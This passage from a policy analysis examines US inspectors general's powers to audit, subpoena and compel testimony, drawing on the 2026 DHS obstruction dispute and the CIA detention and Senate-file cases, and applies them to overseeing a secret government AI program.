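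In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, put pressure on the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, without prohibiting any of his work, so Hayden did not have to give the intelligence committees a statement of reasons. After the agency's operations staff complained that Helgerson was out to get them, Hayden appointed an aide to investigate Helgerson's office. Helgerson then accepted an ombudsman within the office and new internal guidelines for his investigations. Check and Radsan report that defenders of the office saw this as an improper attempt to limit its role.

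The best-documented recent dispute is at the Department of Homeland Security. On March 2, 2026, its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work over several months. He listed 11 refusals in the letter, which Senator Peters (2026) attached to a letter of his own. Nine of the refusals concerned databases. In November 2025, for example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement ended Cuffari's auditors' access to a database they had used for about ten years.

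The other two refusals matter most for secret AI work because they concerned compartmented programs. The programs belonged to intelligence agencies outside the department, which had approved access for Cuffari or his staff. The only remaining step was a briefing by the department's own intelligence office to read them in, which Cuffari called "purely ministerial". The office declined to hold the briefing, which it could do without any official determining that an audit endangered national security. One refusal held up a review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats, which Cuffari opened after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The other held up a criminal investigation with national-security implications.

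The department's general counsel, James Percival, had defended its position in a January 30 letter. He wanted the inspector general to justify requests under a test with "six distinct variables" and accused the office of seeking unlimited, real-time access to every information system. Secretary Kristi Noem also denied blocking investigations in House testimony in March. Cuffari replied that he had never asked for unlimited access and that Percival had cited no law restricting it.

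The department has a point on some of the databases. In at least two cases it provided or offered extracts instead of direct access, so the dispute was partly about how auditors would get the data. But extracts let the department choose what the auditors see, and Cuffari's staff couldn't check whether those they received were complete. The argument also doesn't explain the two refused briefings. Cuffari's credibility is open to question, because in 2024 his fellow inspectors general recommended that President Biden consider removing him for misconduct. Still, he was a Trump appointee with no obvious partisan reason to attack Trump's department, and he supported his complaint with dates and project numbers.

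During the dispute, the department's general counsel repeatedly "reminded" the inspector general's office that the secretary could stop its investigations, according to a February 5 letter to Noem from Senator Duckworth (2026). Duckworth called the reminders an implied threat. NBC News (2026) reported that she had also learned that the department asked the office on January 29 to list every active audit, inspection and criminal investigation. Cuffari said Noem wanted the list so that she could consider which cases to terminate. But he had never received a formal notice from her or any previous secretary, and Duckworth wrote that no secretary had invoked the power since the department was created.

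Cuffari's office was slow to investigate after Border Patrol agents fatally shot Alex Pretti, a US citizen, and Duckworth suspected that the threats had already deterred it. She had no direct evidence, and a month later Cuffari was willing to accuse the department in public.

His letter caused an uproar in both parties. Trump soon fired Noem in connection with a $220 million advertising campaign that Cuffari was investigating. On March 25, Senators Welch and Blumenthal (2026) asked Cuffari how the obstruction had affected any inquiry into the campaign. Executive Functions raises the possibility that telling Congress worked for Cuffari because the White House already wanted Noem out. A president who strongly supported a secret AI project would have no such reason to side with its inspector general. The effects of the obstruction also outlasted Noem. In August, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy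 hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (Newhouse, 2026) reported the inspector general's finding that a policy from her time had impeded an inquiry into disaster workers who passed over houses displaying support for Trump.

Sometimes an agency head doesn't need to obstruct an audit because the inspector general holds it back. Hegseth's new inspector general, Platte Moring, froze his staff's proposal to evaluate how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review would become political. Congress gets no notice when an inspector general decides not to proceed.

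### Is notice to Congress enough?

The argument for letting an agency head prohibit an audit is that the audit itself could expose secrets. Auditors interview people, copy records and write drafts, and each of these creates another way for a source's name or a planned operation to leak. Because the agency head is responsible for the operation, they should be able to stop the audit. Congress accepted this argument but required written notice in return. Without the power, a president might still claim constitutional authority to keep secrets from inspectors general, and might not tell Congress.

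The CIA director's power to stop an audit was part of a compromise after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly armed the Contras despite a congressional ban. The agency's inspector general, who then served at the director's discretion, had missed important facts that other investigators found. Congress decided to make the office independent. The director, William Webster, objected that CIA employees would be less forthcoming if the inspector general's reports went to Congress. Congress created the new office anyway but let the director block its work. Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, concluded that the new office had more autonomy than the old one but less than other statutory inspectors general.

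Critics can reply that the notice tells Congress too little, because it reports that an official has blocked an audit but not what the auditors had found or were about to find. None of the seven provisions requires anyone to give Congress the evidence, and the official who blocked the audit supplies the reasons for doing so. The inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community may send the committees comments, but they see the director's statement only as far as the protection of sources and methods allows, so they could be responding without having seen its main argument.

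The effect of a block depends on when it comes. Bromwich had a finished report in 1998, and its release settled the question. If a CIA director stopped a review of an AI model in its first week, there would be no report to release, and the committees would have only the director's reasons to go on. They could demand records, question the program's managers or cut its funding. But they would need cleared staff who understood the technology and knew what to ask for, and inspector general reports are one of the main ways Congress learns that.

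An inspector general may still be able to tell Congress what the office found before the ban. The provisions cover audits, investigations, access and subpoenas, but they don't expressly suspend the duty to report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. If the auditors had already found a faked safety test, the inspector general could arguably send a seven-day letter about it. However, Reno's use of the power is a precedent for reading it more broadly, because she applied it to publication, which the provision doesn't mention.

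Having to notify Congress may well deter formal bans on audits, since the power has only one known use in more than 40 years. But the requirement may also have encouraged officials to block audits informally. The Homeland Security dispute involved 11 refusals and a threat to terminate cases, but no formal notice. Informal methods leave Congress with even less information unless the inspector general complains.

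### Applying the grounds to a secret AI program

The defense secretary could most easily stop an inspector general's audit of the safety tests on a secret AI model. If the military trained the model on intercepted messages or planned to use it to analyze them, the audit would probably need information on "intelligence matters". If commanders planned to use the model in combat, the tests might reveal operational plans. The catch-all would probably cover the rest, because a foreign government could learn a lot from the model's weights, its training methods or a list of its weaknesses.

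These grounds concern how dangerous the information would be if it became public or reached an enemy, not how likely cleared auditors are to leak it. That likelihood matters only when the secretary decides whether a ban is "necessary". The law leaves that judgment to the secretary, who would have a good reason to stop auditors from copying the weights onto their own computers but a poor one to stop them from reading test results inside the program's own building.

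To stop the audit, the Director of National Intelligence or the CIA director would have to find that it threatened "vital" interests. Even if the model was among the country's most important secrets, as either could plausibly say, that would be a reason to use careful auditors rather than to block the audit. The CIA director can stop only the CIA's inspector general, so the inspector general of the intelligence community could take up the same questions until the Director of National Intelligence issued a separate ban. If both issued bans, the intelligence committees would get two statements of reasons, which might make them more suspicious than one would.

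An inspector general would have the strongest legal position at an Energy Department laboratory. If the laboratory trained a model on nuclear-weapons designs, the secretary could bar access to the training data, and probably to the weights and any test answers that revealed the designs. It would be much harder to bar access to a general-purpose model trained on public text and code. The secretary could still withhold intelligence, such as reports on a rival country's AI program, but this power would mostly not cover capability tests, data-center security or decisions to continue after a failed test. Even if the secretary withheld key records, the inspector general could keep the audit open and report on what was missing.

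The remaining powers matter more for the government's classified process for testing companies' models than for training a model. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security share that process under the June 2026 executive order. The Treasury secretary can withhold policy deliberations whose disclosure could significantly influence the economy or markets. A decision about which company may release its model, and when, could easily move share prices, so the secretary might be able to block an audit of that decision without claiming any threat to national security. The Homeland Security secretary could block an audit to protect intelligence or counterterrorism information, and need only find that doing so would prevent its disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice* would allow the attorney general to keep the department's inspector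 general away from an open investigation into a leak from the program. The order requires the other departments to consult the commerce secretary, who has no statutory power to stop an audit, so the Commerce Department's inspector general could audit that department's part in the process.

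## Whom can an inspector general compel to hand over records or testify?

Most inspectors general can order a private company or person to produce records, and a court can enforce the order. Of the offices likely to cover a classified AI program, only the Defense Department's can also compel testimony, and that power is limited to people outside the federal government. The other offices mostly depend on witnesses agreeing to talk, which becomes a problem when an official resigns or an engineer changes jobs.

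### How a documentary subpoena works

An inspector general can issue a documentary subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, without asking a judge. The U.S. Code lets the office demand documents, electronic data and "any tangible thing" it needs for its work. Investigators draft a list of what they want, the office's lawyers check it, and the office serves it on a company with a deadline. The two sides then often negotiate how much the company must produce.

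If the company refuses, the inspector general can't fine it and has to ask a federal district court to order it to comply. A company that defies the court risks being held in contempt. Inspectors general generally rely on Justice Department lawyers to bring these cases, and if the president strongly supports an AI project, the attorney general might not want to enforce the subpoena.

When a case reaches a judge, the inspector general usually has the easier argument. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in United States v. Morton Salt, an agency's demand for records is enforceable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the records are reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence of a crime. In 1986 a federal appeals court upheld the Defense Department inspector general's subpoena for the internal audit reports of Westinghouse, a large contractor.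 But in 1993 another appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena from the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general, who was routinely checking whether railroads had paid their taxes. The court thought the agencies that ran the program should do such checks, rather than the inspector general.

By that reasoning, an inspector general could probably get a company's safety test results for a model the government paid it to build. The office would have much more trouble if it ordered every AI company to send its test results each quarter, since that would look like regulation.

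An inspector general can't subpoena a federal agency. The law already requires agencies to give their inspectors general access to records, and enforcing a subpoena would mean one part of the executive branch taking another to court. An inspector general therefore has little recourse when an agency stalls. Christopher Fox, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, gives an example in his *Statement for the Record* (2026) to the House Intelligence Committee. In January 2026 he asked an intelligence agency, including its own inspector general's office, for records about an investigation of employees of the Director of National Intelligence. The agency's inspector general's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it was already eight days into its own review of the matter.

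The IC IG and the CIA's inspector general also may not issue subpoenas on behalf of the agencies they oversee, according to the U.S. Code. Congress presumably didn't want spy agencies to use an inspector general's subpoena power to collect records inside the United States. The IC IG seldom seems to need subpoenas for its own work. Its *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists none issued by the office between October 2025 and March 2026. In the same period, the office helped the Justice Department and other agencies obtain eight grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors use in criminal cases.

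### Who can compel testimony

| Inspector general | Can subpoena records from companies and individuals? | Can compel people outside the government to answer questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department IG | Yes | Yes, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice |
| NSA and Energy Department IGs | Yes | No |
| IC IG | Yes | No, but has a right of access to the staff of any intelligence agency's contractors |
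| CIA IG | Yes | No, but has a right of access to the staff of the CIA's contractors |

Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector general the power to subpoena testimony in 2009. Under the U.S. Code, the office must notify the attorney general a week before it issues a subpoena, but the attorney general has no stated power to object. The defense secretary can stop a subpoena on national-security grounds. The office can't subpoena testimony from federal employees, but the department can discipline them if they refuse to cooperate. Once an official resigns from the Defense Department, the inspector general can subpoena them, while the CIA's inspector general can't compel testimony from an official who has resigned.

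The Defense Department's inspector general has rarely used its power to subpoena testimony. During an earlier debate about extending that power to other inspectors general, Federal News Network reported that the office had issued three testimonial subpoenas since 2009. The power can still help when it isn't used, because a witness who knows that a subpoena may follow has a reason to agree to an interview.

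The Defense Department's inspector general has jurisdiction over the NSA, and so could probably compel a former NSA official to testify even though the NSA's own inspector general could not. But no inspector general for the intelligence agencies can subpoena former CIA staff for testimony unless the CIA program also involves the Defense Department.

The threat of dismissal gives the two intelligence inspectors general some leverage over contractors' employees, but it is weaker than a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence, or an official the director recommends, is responsible for imposing the penalty in IC IG cases. An employee who is about to leave also has little reason to fear it.

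### What happens when witnesses decline

The inspectors general who reviewed the warrantless surveillance program in 2009 could not interview several of the people who had created it, because they declined. These included John Yoo, former attorney general John Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet, former White House chief of staff Andrew Card and David Addington, the vice president's former counsel. The inspectors general had Yoo's legal opinions on the program but could not ask him how he came to write them almost alone. Three months after the inspectors general published their report, Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector general the power to subpoena testimony.

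The Justice Department's inspector general, who has no such subpoena, has had the same trouble. Former attorney general Jeff Sessions declined an interview for a 2021 report on the policy he had announced that separated migrant families at the border. Former FBI director James Comey agreed to an interview for a 2019 report on the FBI's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but he chose not to have his security clearance restored, so investigators couldn't show him classified documents to jog his memory. Former staff of a secret AI program would present the same difficulty, and a subpoena wouldn't fully solve it, because witnesses who can't see the records may truthfully say they don't remember them.

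Lacking the power to compel testimony can delay an investigation. In March 2021 the IC IG's office began investigating a former senior intelligence official who had joined a large intelligence contractor and was allegedly contacting current employees to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Fox told Congress that because his office couldn't compel testimony, it had to work through the Justice Department to arrange an interview, which didn't take place until December 2024. The statute gives the IC IG access to employees of intelligence contractors, including this former official, but that right didn't get investigators a prompt interview. By June 2026 the Justice Department was close to a civil settlement.

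Even when a contractor's employee is still in the job, other agencies can delay an inspector general's investigation. In June 2021 a contractor searched the security files of 159 people without permission. Fox's office had to wait 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before interviewing the contractor, and removing that person took another 15 months.

### Attempts to extend the power

Inspectors general have asked Congress for years to give all of them the power to subpoena testimony. CIGIE, their joint council, wants that power added to the Inspector General Act and to the laws for the CIA's inspector general and the IC IG. It argues that a single employee's resignation can badly damage a review of that employee's work. The request is on CIGIE's list for the current Congress but isn't one of the council's top three priorities.

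The House took up the *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) in September 2018. *The Push to Grow the Capacity of Inspectors General* (Gestiehr, 2024) examines a later Senate bill, S. 1794, and its opponents' concerns. The House passed the Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act during the 2021–2022 Congress. Under that bill, an inspector general would have had to notify the attorney general and get a panel of other inspectors general to approve each subpoena. Congress put several other parts of the bill into the annual defense act in December 2022 but left out the subpoena provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023).

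Some members of Congress feared that inspectors general would abuse the power to subpoena testimony if nobody checked them. An inspector general who questions a suspect too early can also interfere with a criminal prosecution. Congress tried to address both problems in 2022, when it gave the power to the Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general alone. The attorney general could block a subpoena that would interfere with an ongoing investigation, and the power would expire on May 31, 2025, unless Congress renewed it. The office issued two testimonial subpoenas between June and September 2022.

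The Congressional Research Service also suggests that new procedures may be hard to justify if inspectors general would seldom use the power. The small numbers at Defense and Veterans Affairs support that doubt, but they also make widespread abuse look unlikely. Inspectors general particularly dislike expiry dates on the power. Federal News Network quoted Allison Lerner, then the National Science Foundation's inspector general, who wanted at least ten years of experience with it before it could lapse.

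The *Fast Action for Lawful Compliance with Oversight Needs Act of 2025*, which Senator Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would give employees and contractors 60 days to comply with an inspector general's requests, including interview requests, but it doesn't mention former employees. It would also leave punishment to the agency head. The bill covers only offices under the Inspector General Act, so it would not help the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community.

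The *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* would give the IC IG's office the law enforcement powers that 25 other offices have to carry firearms, make arrests and carry out search warrants. Its sponsors complain that the Justice Department has declined to investigate more than 75 percent of the IC IG's referrals, partly because classification makes it hard to build a full case, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Grassley Act to Provide IC Inspector General with Critical Law Enforcement* (2026). The bill's text does not include a power to compel testimony, although Fox told Congress that it would let his staff "compel testimony". With a warrant, investigators could take a suspect's laptop, but they could not make the suspect explain what was on it. To get a warrant, they would need probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime, which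 a review of careless safety testing might never produce.

Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee put these powers into its annual intelligence bill in July 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee's version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a clause stating that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. The clause names the director, not the inspector general, but the IC IG's office is part of the director's organization, so the two chambers may have to agree on how much police power to allow there.

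### Records that only an AI company holds

An inspector general can subpoena a contractor's records whether or not the contract mentions audits. A good audit clause still helps, because it lets the agency demand the records, and the inspector general can then get them from the agency without going to court.

The standard audit clause in negotiated federal contracts lets the government examine the records behind a contractor's costs and prices, generally for three years after the final payment, but it wasn't written to cover failed safety tests or engineers' arguments about them. The government also often buys AI on commercial terms or through special agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules. In June 2025 the Defense Department used one of these, called an "other transaction" agreement, for a prototype project with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Many terms that are fixed in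 a standard contract are negotiable in such an agreement, so an inspector general's rights under it may depend on what access the department negotiated.

A useful clause for a secret model would name the training logs, all test results (including those from abandoned tests) and saved copies of the model, and state how long the company must keep them. It could also require the company to make its engineers available for interviews.

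An inspector general can't use a subpoena to recover records that nobody kept. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning the company doesn't store the government's questions or the model's answers. Agencies have good reason to want this, because a log of what intelligence officers asked a model would be very valuable to a foreign spy. But if the agency doesn't keep its own copy, an inspector general can't later find out how officials used the model. Deleting records to obstruct an investigation is a crime, but routine deletion under a contract, before anyone suspects anything, usually isn't.

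Forethought proposes that the government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which agencies may not destroy at will. This seems better than making companies keep the logs, because they would stay on government systems and the inspector general could get them through the ordinary right of access instead of a subpoena.

An inspector general's power over people changes when they move between AI companies and the government. An engineer who joins an agency has to cooperate as an employee, but mostly no longer has to after returning to industry. Some people work in both at once. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four current and former technology executives, with backgrounds at OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, as part-time reserve officers. The Defense inspector general could probably subpoena such a person about company business, because a reservist who isn't on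 active duty generally doesn't count as a federal employee.

### An engineer leaves before the interview

Suppose an inspector general hears that the managers of a secret model left a failed safety test out of their report. The government engineer who ran the test resigned last week to join a private laboratory. The test files are still in the program, so the inspector general can get them without her. But only she and her manager know whether he told her to leave the result out.

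Any of the offices can invite her to a voluntary interview with cleared investigators in a secure room. They can also subpoena notes or messages she kept. Her manager has to cooperate if he still works for the government. If she declines to talk, what happens next depends on where the project was.

The Defense Department's inspector general can subpoena a witness's testimony after notifying the attorney general and waiting seven days. If the witness ignores the subpoena, a court can order her to appear, though she can still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her. The NSA's inspector general can't subpoena testimony and should ask the Defense inspector general to conduct the interview or run a joint review.

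The Energy Department's inspector general can't compel her to talk either. Its agents can seek a search warrant if they have probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, such as knowingly submitting a false test report to the government.

The IC IG should find out whether her new laboratory has a contract with any intelligence agency. If it does, the office has a right of access to her as a contractor's employee, and she could lose her job for refusing to cooperate. The CIA's inspector general can make the same argument only if the laboratory works for the CIA. Either office could also refer a suspected crime to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors could call her before a grand jury. But if the manager thought the test was badly designed and told her to drop it, there may be no crime to refer, and neither office could make her describe the conversation.

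## What did the CIA inspector general's inquiries into detention and the Senate report achieve?

In January 2003 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began a review of the agency's secret program for detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects. His staff visited the prisons and found that interrogators had gone well beyond what government lawyers had approved. The CIA suspended its harsh methods after he reported in 2004, but it was using most of them again about two months later. Prosecutors convicted only one person, a contractor. In 2014 a later inspector general found that CIA staff had improperly searched the files of a Senate committee that was studying the same program, but the agency punished nobody. Lawsuits and congressional inquiries have since made much of the record public, which makes this the best-documented case of an inspector general overseeing a highly secret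 US program.

### Why Congress made the office independent

After the Iran-Contra affair, congressional investigators concluded that the CIA's old inspector general's office, which answered to the director, had lacked the "manpower, resources, and tenacity" to find key facts. A senator repeated the complaint at a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on a bill to replace the office. The staff also had a reason to go easy on their colleagues, because inspectors, and even the inspector general, often went back to work in the parts of the agency they had investigated, according to the CIA's own history of the office. Under the 1989 law, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the appointment.

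Helgerson became inspector general in 2002. He was a career CIA officer, so critics couldn't easily dismiss him as an outsider.

### How the review started

Helgerson's office learned of the program in November 2002, when James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told it that the agency was detaining and interrogating terrorists at sites abroad, according to the published text of the CIA Office of Inspector General's review, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004). By then the program was months old. The CIA had captured Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner, in March. In August, Justice Department lawyers approved ten "enhanced interrogation techniques" for use on him, including confinement in a dark box, sleep deprivation for up to 11 days, and the waterboard. In waterboarding, interrogators tie a prisoner to a sloping bench and pour water over a cloth on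 his face, which makes him feel that he is drowning. They did this to Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

In January 2003 Pavitt told the office about allegations that staff had used unauthorized methods on a second prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked it to investigate. The office had also heard that some employees were worried about human rights violations at an overseas site. Helgerson opened a review of the whole program that month and finished it on May 7, 2004.

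The CIA's inspector general had good access. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Procedures and Resources*, an appendix to the review, lists a team of 12, who collected more than 38,000 pages of documents and conducted more than 100 interviews, including one with the director, George Tenet. They also visited interrogation sites and watched 92 videotapes. The published text mentions no refusal of access, though the CIA has blacked out much of it. Tenet had the power to stop the review, but there is no sign that he tried to use it. One reason may be that the head of operations had asked for part of the investigation. The NSA's inspector general received no such request to investigate the warrantless surveillance program.

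### What the investigators found

A CIA lawyer had watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported that they matched both the Justice Department's guidance and the written record. Helgerson's staff watched the same tapes in May 2003, compared them with the site's logs and cables, and disagreed. They counted 83 uses of the waterboard, most shorter than ten seconds. Eleven tapes were blank, two were almost blank and two were broken. A 21-hour period that included two waterboard sessions was missing from the tapes. The technique also differed from the one the lawyers had approved. They had described an interrogator applying water to a cloth in a controlled way, but on the tapes interrogators continuously poured large volumes of it. One interrogator explained that the CIA's version was different because it was "for real".

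The Justice Department had also relied on the CIA's assurance that interrogators would not repeat the techniques many times. The CIA review reported that they used the waterboard 183 times in March 2003 on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. According to the CIA's general counsel, Attorney General John Ashcroft had heard a figure of 119 and still considered the agency well within the legal opinion.

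An inspector general could check a secret AI program's safety reports against its raw test results, much as Helgerson's staff checked the lawyer's account against the tapes.

Some of the abuses had no approval. An officer not trained as an interrogator cocked an unloaded handgun next to al-Nashiri's head, and revved a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded. Officers admitted to staging mock executions. One officer pressed on a prisoner's neck until the prisoner began to pass out, shook him awake, and did it twice more. An interrogator reported that colleagues had threatened to kill Mohammed's children if there was another attack on the United States. The inspector general's office found some of the allegations too disputed to settle. It put much of the blame on poor guidance, since Tenet had not issued formal rules for interrogation until January 2003.

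The agency's doctors told the investigators that nobody had consulted them when the CIA first weighed the risks of the techniques. They had also objected that the psychologists who carried out the interrogations were helping to judge whether the interrogations worked. In its 2013 response to the Senate committee, the CIA accepted that it had allowed this conflict of interest. An AI program would have the same problem if the engineers who built a model also graded its safety tests.

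Helgerson was more cautious about whether the interrogations had worked. He credited the program with intelligence that helped identify and capture terrorists, but he couldn't tell how much of it came from the harsh techniques. Abu Zubaydah gave more information after he was waterboarded, but the length of his detention might have been the reason.

### Who objected, and who could read it

Pavitt had asked for an investigation of al-Nashiri's treatment, but he strongly defended the program. In a memo to the inspector general on February 27, 2004, Pavitt (2004) gave detailed accounts of intelligence that he attributed to the techniques. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later checked 20 of the CIA's most prominent claims of this kind. The summary of its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found all 20 wrong in fundamental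 respects. In some cases, the success had nothing to do with what prisoners said under the techniques or afterwards. In the others, the CIA could have got the information elsewhere, or had got it from the prisoner before using the techniques. The committee named the inspector general's office among those to whom the CIA had made inaccurate claims.

Helgerson's staff could use tapes, logs and interviews to establish what the interrogators had done. To find out what the program had gained, they would have had to trace each claimed success through the whole agency's files. The Senate staff did this, but they needed more than three years and over six million pages. The CIA still disputes the committee's broader conclusions about the program.

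The Justice Department also objected to how the review described its legal advice. Helgerson (2004) replied on July 2 that recalling and rewriting the review wasn't practicable, but that he would send the department's comments out with any future copies.

Few copies of the report existed. Helgerson sent one on May 17, 2004, to Brent Scowcroft, who chaired a White House board that advises the president on the legality of intelligence work, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004). The leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees could also read it that year. But Senator Dianne Feinstein, who later chaired the Senate committee, said in a 2014 speech that the CIA did not brief the committee's other members on the program until September 2006.

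The public waited longer to see the inspector general's review. The American Civil Liberties Union requested the CIA's records on detention in 2003 and 2004, but a judge allowed the government to withhold everything from the inspector general's files. According to notes on a CIA index of the documents, the government released the review, with heavy redactions, on August 24, 2009, while an appeal was pending. In 2016 it released a fuller version with details about the psychologists and the use of cold water.

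### What changed in the program

The review did not restrain the interrogators while it was under way. Helgerson's staff had already been investigating the program for two months when interrogators used the waterboard on Mohammed 183 times. Tenet issued his rules for interrogation the month the review began, but the CIA had started training interrogators two months earlier, so managers were probably already trying to tighten control.

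The finished report had more effect. Jack Goldsmith, then head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, saw that the techniques Helgerson described differed slightly from the ones his office had approved, and he raised this with the CIA. By early June 2004, Tenet had suspended all the techniques until the agency had new legal advice. In July, Ashcroft approved nine of the original ten, all but the waterboard, and by August interrogators were using them on a new prisoner. The CIA did not waterboard anyone after March 2003, although Justice Department lawyers approved the technique again in 2005.

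Helgerson warned in 2004 that the program would cause the CIA serious political and legal trouble, and that nobody had decided what would eventually happen to the prisoners. The Bush administration did not close the program in response. It lasted until January 2009, when President Obama signed an order that barred the CIA from long-term detention and limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual.

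The CIA blacked out Helgerson's recommendations when it released the review, but the Senate study disclosed one of them, which was to assess properly whether the techniques worked. In its 2013 response to the study, the CIA admitted that it had never done a comprehensive and independent analysis of their effectiveness.

### Who was punished

The Justice Department decided on September 11, 2003, not to prosecute anyone over the handgun and the drill, and left the matter to the CIA. The department did prosecute David Passaro, a CIA contractor who had beaten an Afghan prisoner at a base in Asadabad in June 2003. The prisoner died, and a jury convicted Passaro of assault in 2006. Helgerson's office continued to investigate other claims of abuse, including those of 16 prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, according to one of its later reports.

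On the day the government released the review in 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder asked a federal prosecutor, John Durham, to look again at the interrogations. Durham opened full criminal investigations into two deaths in custody, and the Justice Department closed both in 2012 without charges. Convicting interrogators for using the approved techniques would have been hard, because the department had told them in writing that these were legal. That advice doesn't explain why the CIA did so little to discipline its own staff. In 2013 the agency conceded that it "fell short" in holding individuals accountable for poor performance and management failures.

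Helgerson's earlier work also made it harder for him to investigate the destruction of the videotapes. CIA officials destroyed them in 2005, and the Justice Department began to examine this at the end of 2007. In his next semiannual report, Helgerson (2008) explained that he had withdrawn from a follow-on investigation because he had helped prepare the 2004 review. His staff were among the few people who had watched the tapes, so they were potential witnesses.

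### The director investigates the inspector general

By then Michael Hayden, the new director, had ordered an inquiry into the conduct of Helgerson and his staff, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry targets its own watchdog* (2007) revealed in October. Helgerson had angered senior people with the detention review and a separate report that blamed Tenet and others for failures before the September 11 attacks. Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence to make Hayden stop the inquiry. A CIA spokesman insisted that it was a "straightforward management review, nothing more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers criticize CIA inquiry*.

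The inquiry ended around the turn of the year, and Helgerson accepted more than a dozen procedural changes. Besides the new ombudsman, the Los Angeles Times' *CIA places controls on its inspector general* lists equipment to record interviews and a website where employees could get advice on finding a lawyer and examine draft reports. Helgerson also promised to finish investigations faster. According to a Las Vegas Sun editorial, a "quality control officer" would oversee his investigators' methods. Emptywheel's *Helgerson's Reports Will Remain Unchanged* (2008) notes that Hayden did not make him revise any earlier report.

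Most of these changes are defensible. A recording protects the investigator as much as the witness, and a person whose career is at stake should be able to correct a draft. The complaint about speed was also reasonable, because some employees had waited years to learn whether the office would clear them. But the director should not have ordered the inquiry himself, because the office's staff would know that their reports had annoyed him enough to put them under suspicion.

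POGO, a group that campaigns for stronger inspectors general, called it "perhaps the most astonishing known infringement of an IG's independence". The group also suggested that Hayden had imposed the changes against Helgerson's will, a charge it later revisited. There is no public evidence that the changes stopped any particular investigation.

### The search of the Senate's files

The destruction of the tapes led the Senate committee to begin investigating the program, and in March 2009 it approved a full study. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents in a building the agency leased, on a computer network it ran. One drive on the network was for the staff's own work. The staff found an internal CIA review in which officers described their misgivings about the treatment of prisoners. The agency had not meant to share the review, and officials told PBS that the staff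 got it because of a glitch in the CIA's firewall.

When the CIA realized this, its director, John Brennan, wanted to know how it had happened. The official who ran the building later wrote that Brennan had told him to use "whatever means necessary" to find out, according to The Intercept (2015). CIA staff then searched the committee's side of the network. Brennan told Feinstein about the search in January 2014, and the inspector general, David Buckley, opened an investigation two weeks later.

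Buckley reported in July that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer staff) had improperly accessed the committee's drive, according to Reuters' *CIA concedes it spied on U.S. Senate investigators, apologizes*. The agency's security office had also run a keyword search on all the Senate staff's emails on the network and read some of them.

The CIA had meanwhile asked the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation of the Senate staff. EPIC's *CIA Releases Redacted Report on Surveillance of Congress* (2015) recounts that Buckley found the CIA's accusations baseless. The search tool that the CIA had given the committee had a flaw that let users find files they weren't supposed to see. But the Senate staff had themselves reported a problem with the tool to the CIA in November 2012, according to emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015).

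The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of the five, as the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) notes. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders and appointed an accountability board to decide on discipline. Evan Bayh, a former senator and committee member, chaired the board. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior CIA officials. In January 2015 the CIA announced that the board had found all five "acted reasonably" in investigating a possible security breach, and that the agency accepted the board's recommendations.

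Buckley and the board mostly agreed about what the five had done but disagreed about the rules. Buckley thought the CIA and the committee had reached a common understanding in 2009 that the staff's drive was private. The board thought this understanding was informal, and that nobody had settled what should happen if the agency suspected a leak. The CIA had given the committee access to millions of highly sensitive documents, and any agency would have wanted to know why a document that should not have been there was on the committee's side of the network. The Washington Times (2015) quoted the board as calling the arrangement "groundbreaking".

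The board's argument could excuse the technicians, who were following orders. It is much less convincing about the decision to search, because the CIA could have asked the committee first. Brennan appointed the board, and three of its five members worked for him. If the account of his instructions is right, the people it was judging had also acted on his orders. The board's conclusion still settled the matter, because the agency decides whether to discipline its own staff.

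Buckley announced his resignation days before the CIA released the board's report. A spokesman quoted by The Intercept said he was leaving for a job in the private sector. Nobody has shown that the agency forced him out. His deputy, Christopher Sharpley, ran the office after he left, and the CIA did not have another Senate-confirmed inspector general until 2021.

### The lost copy of the Senate study

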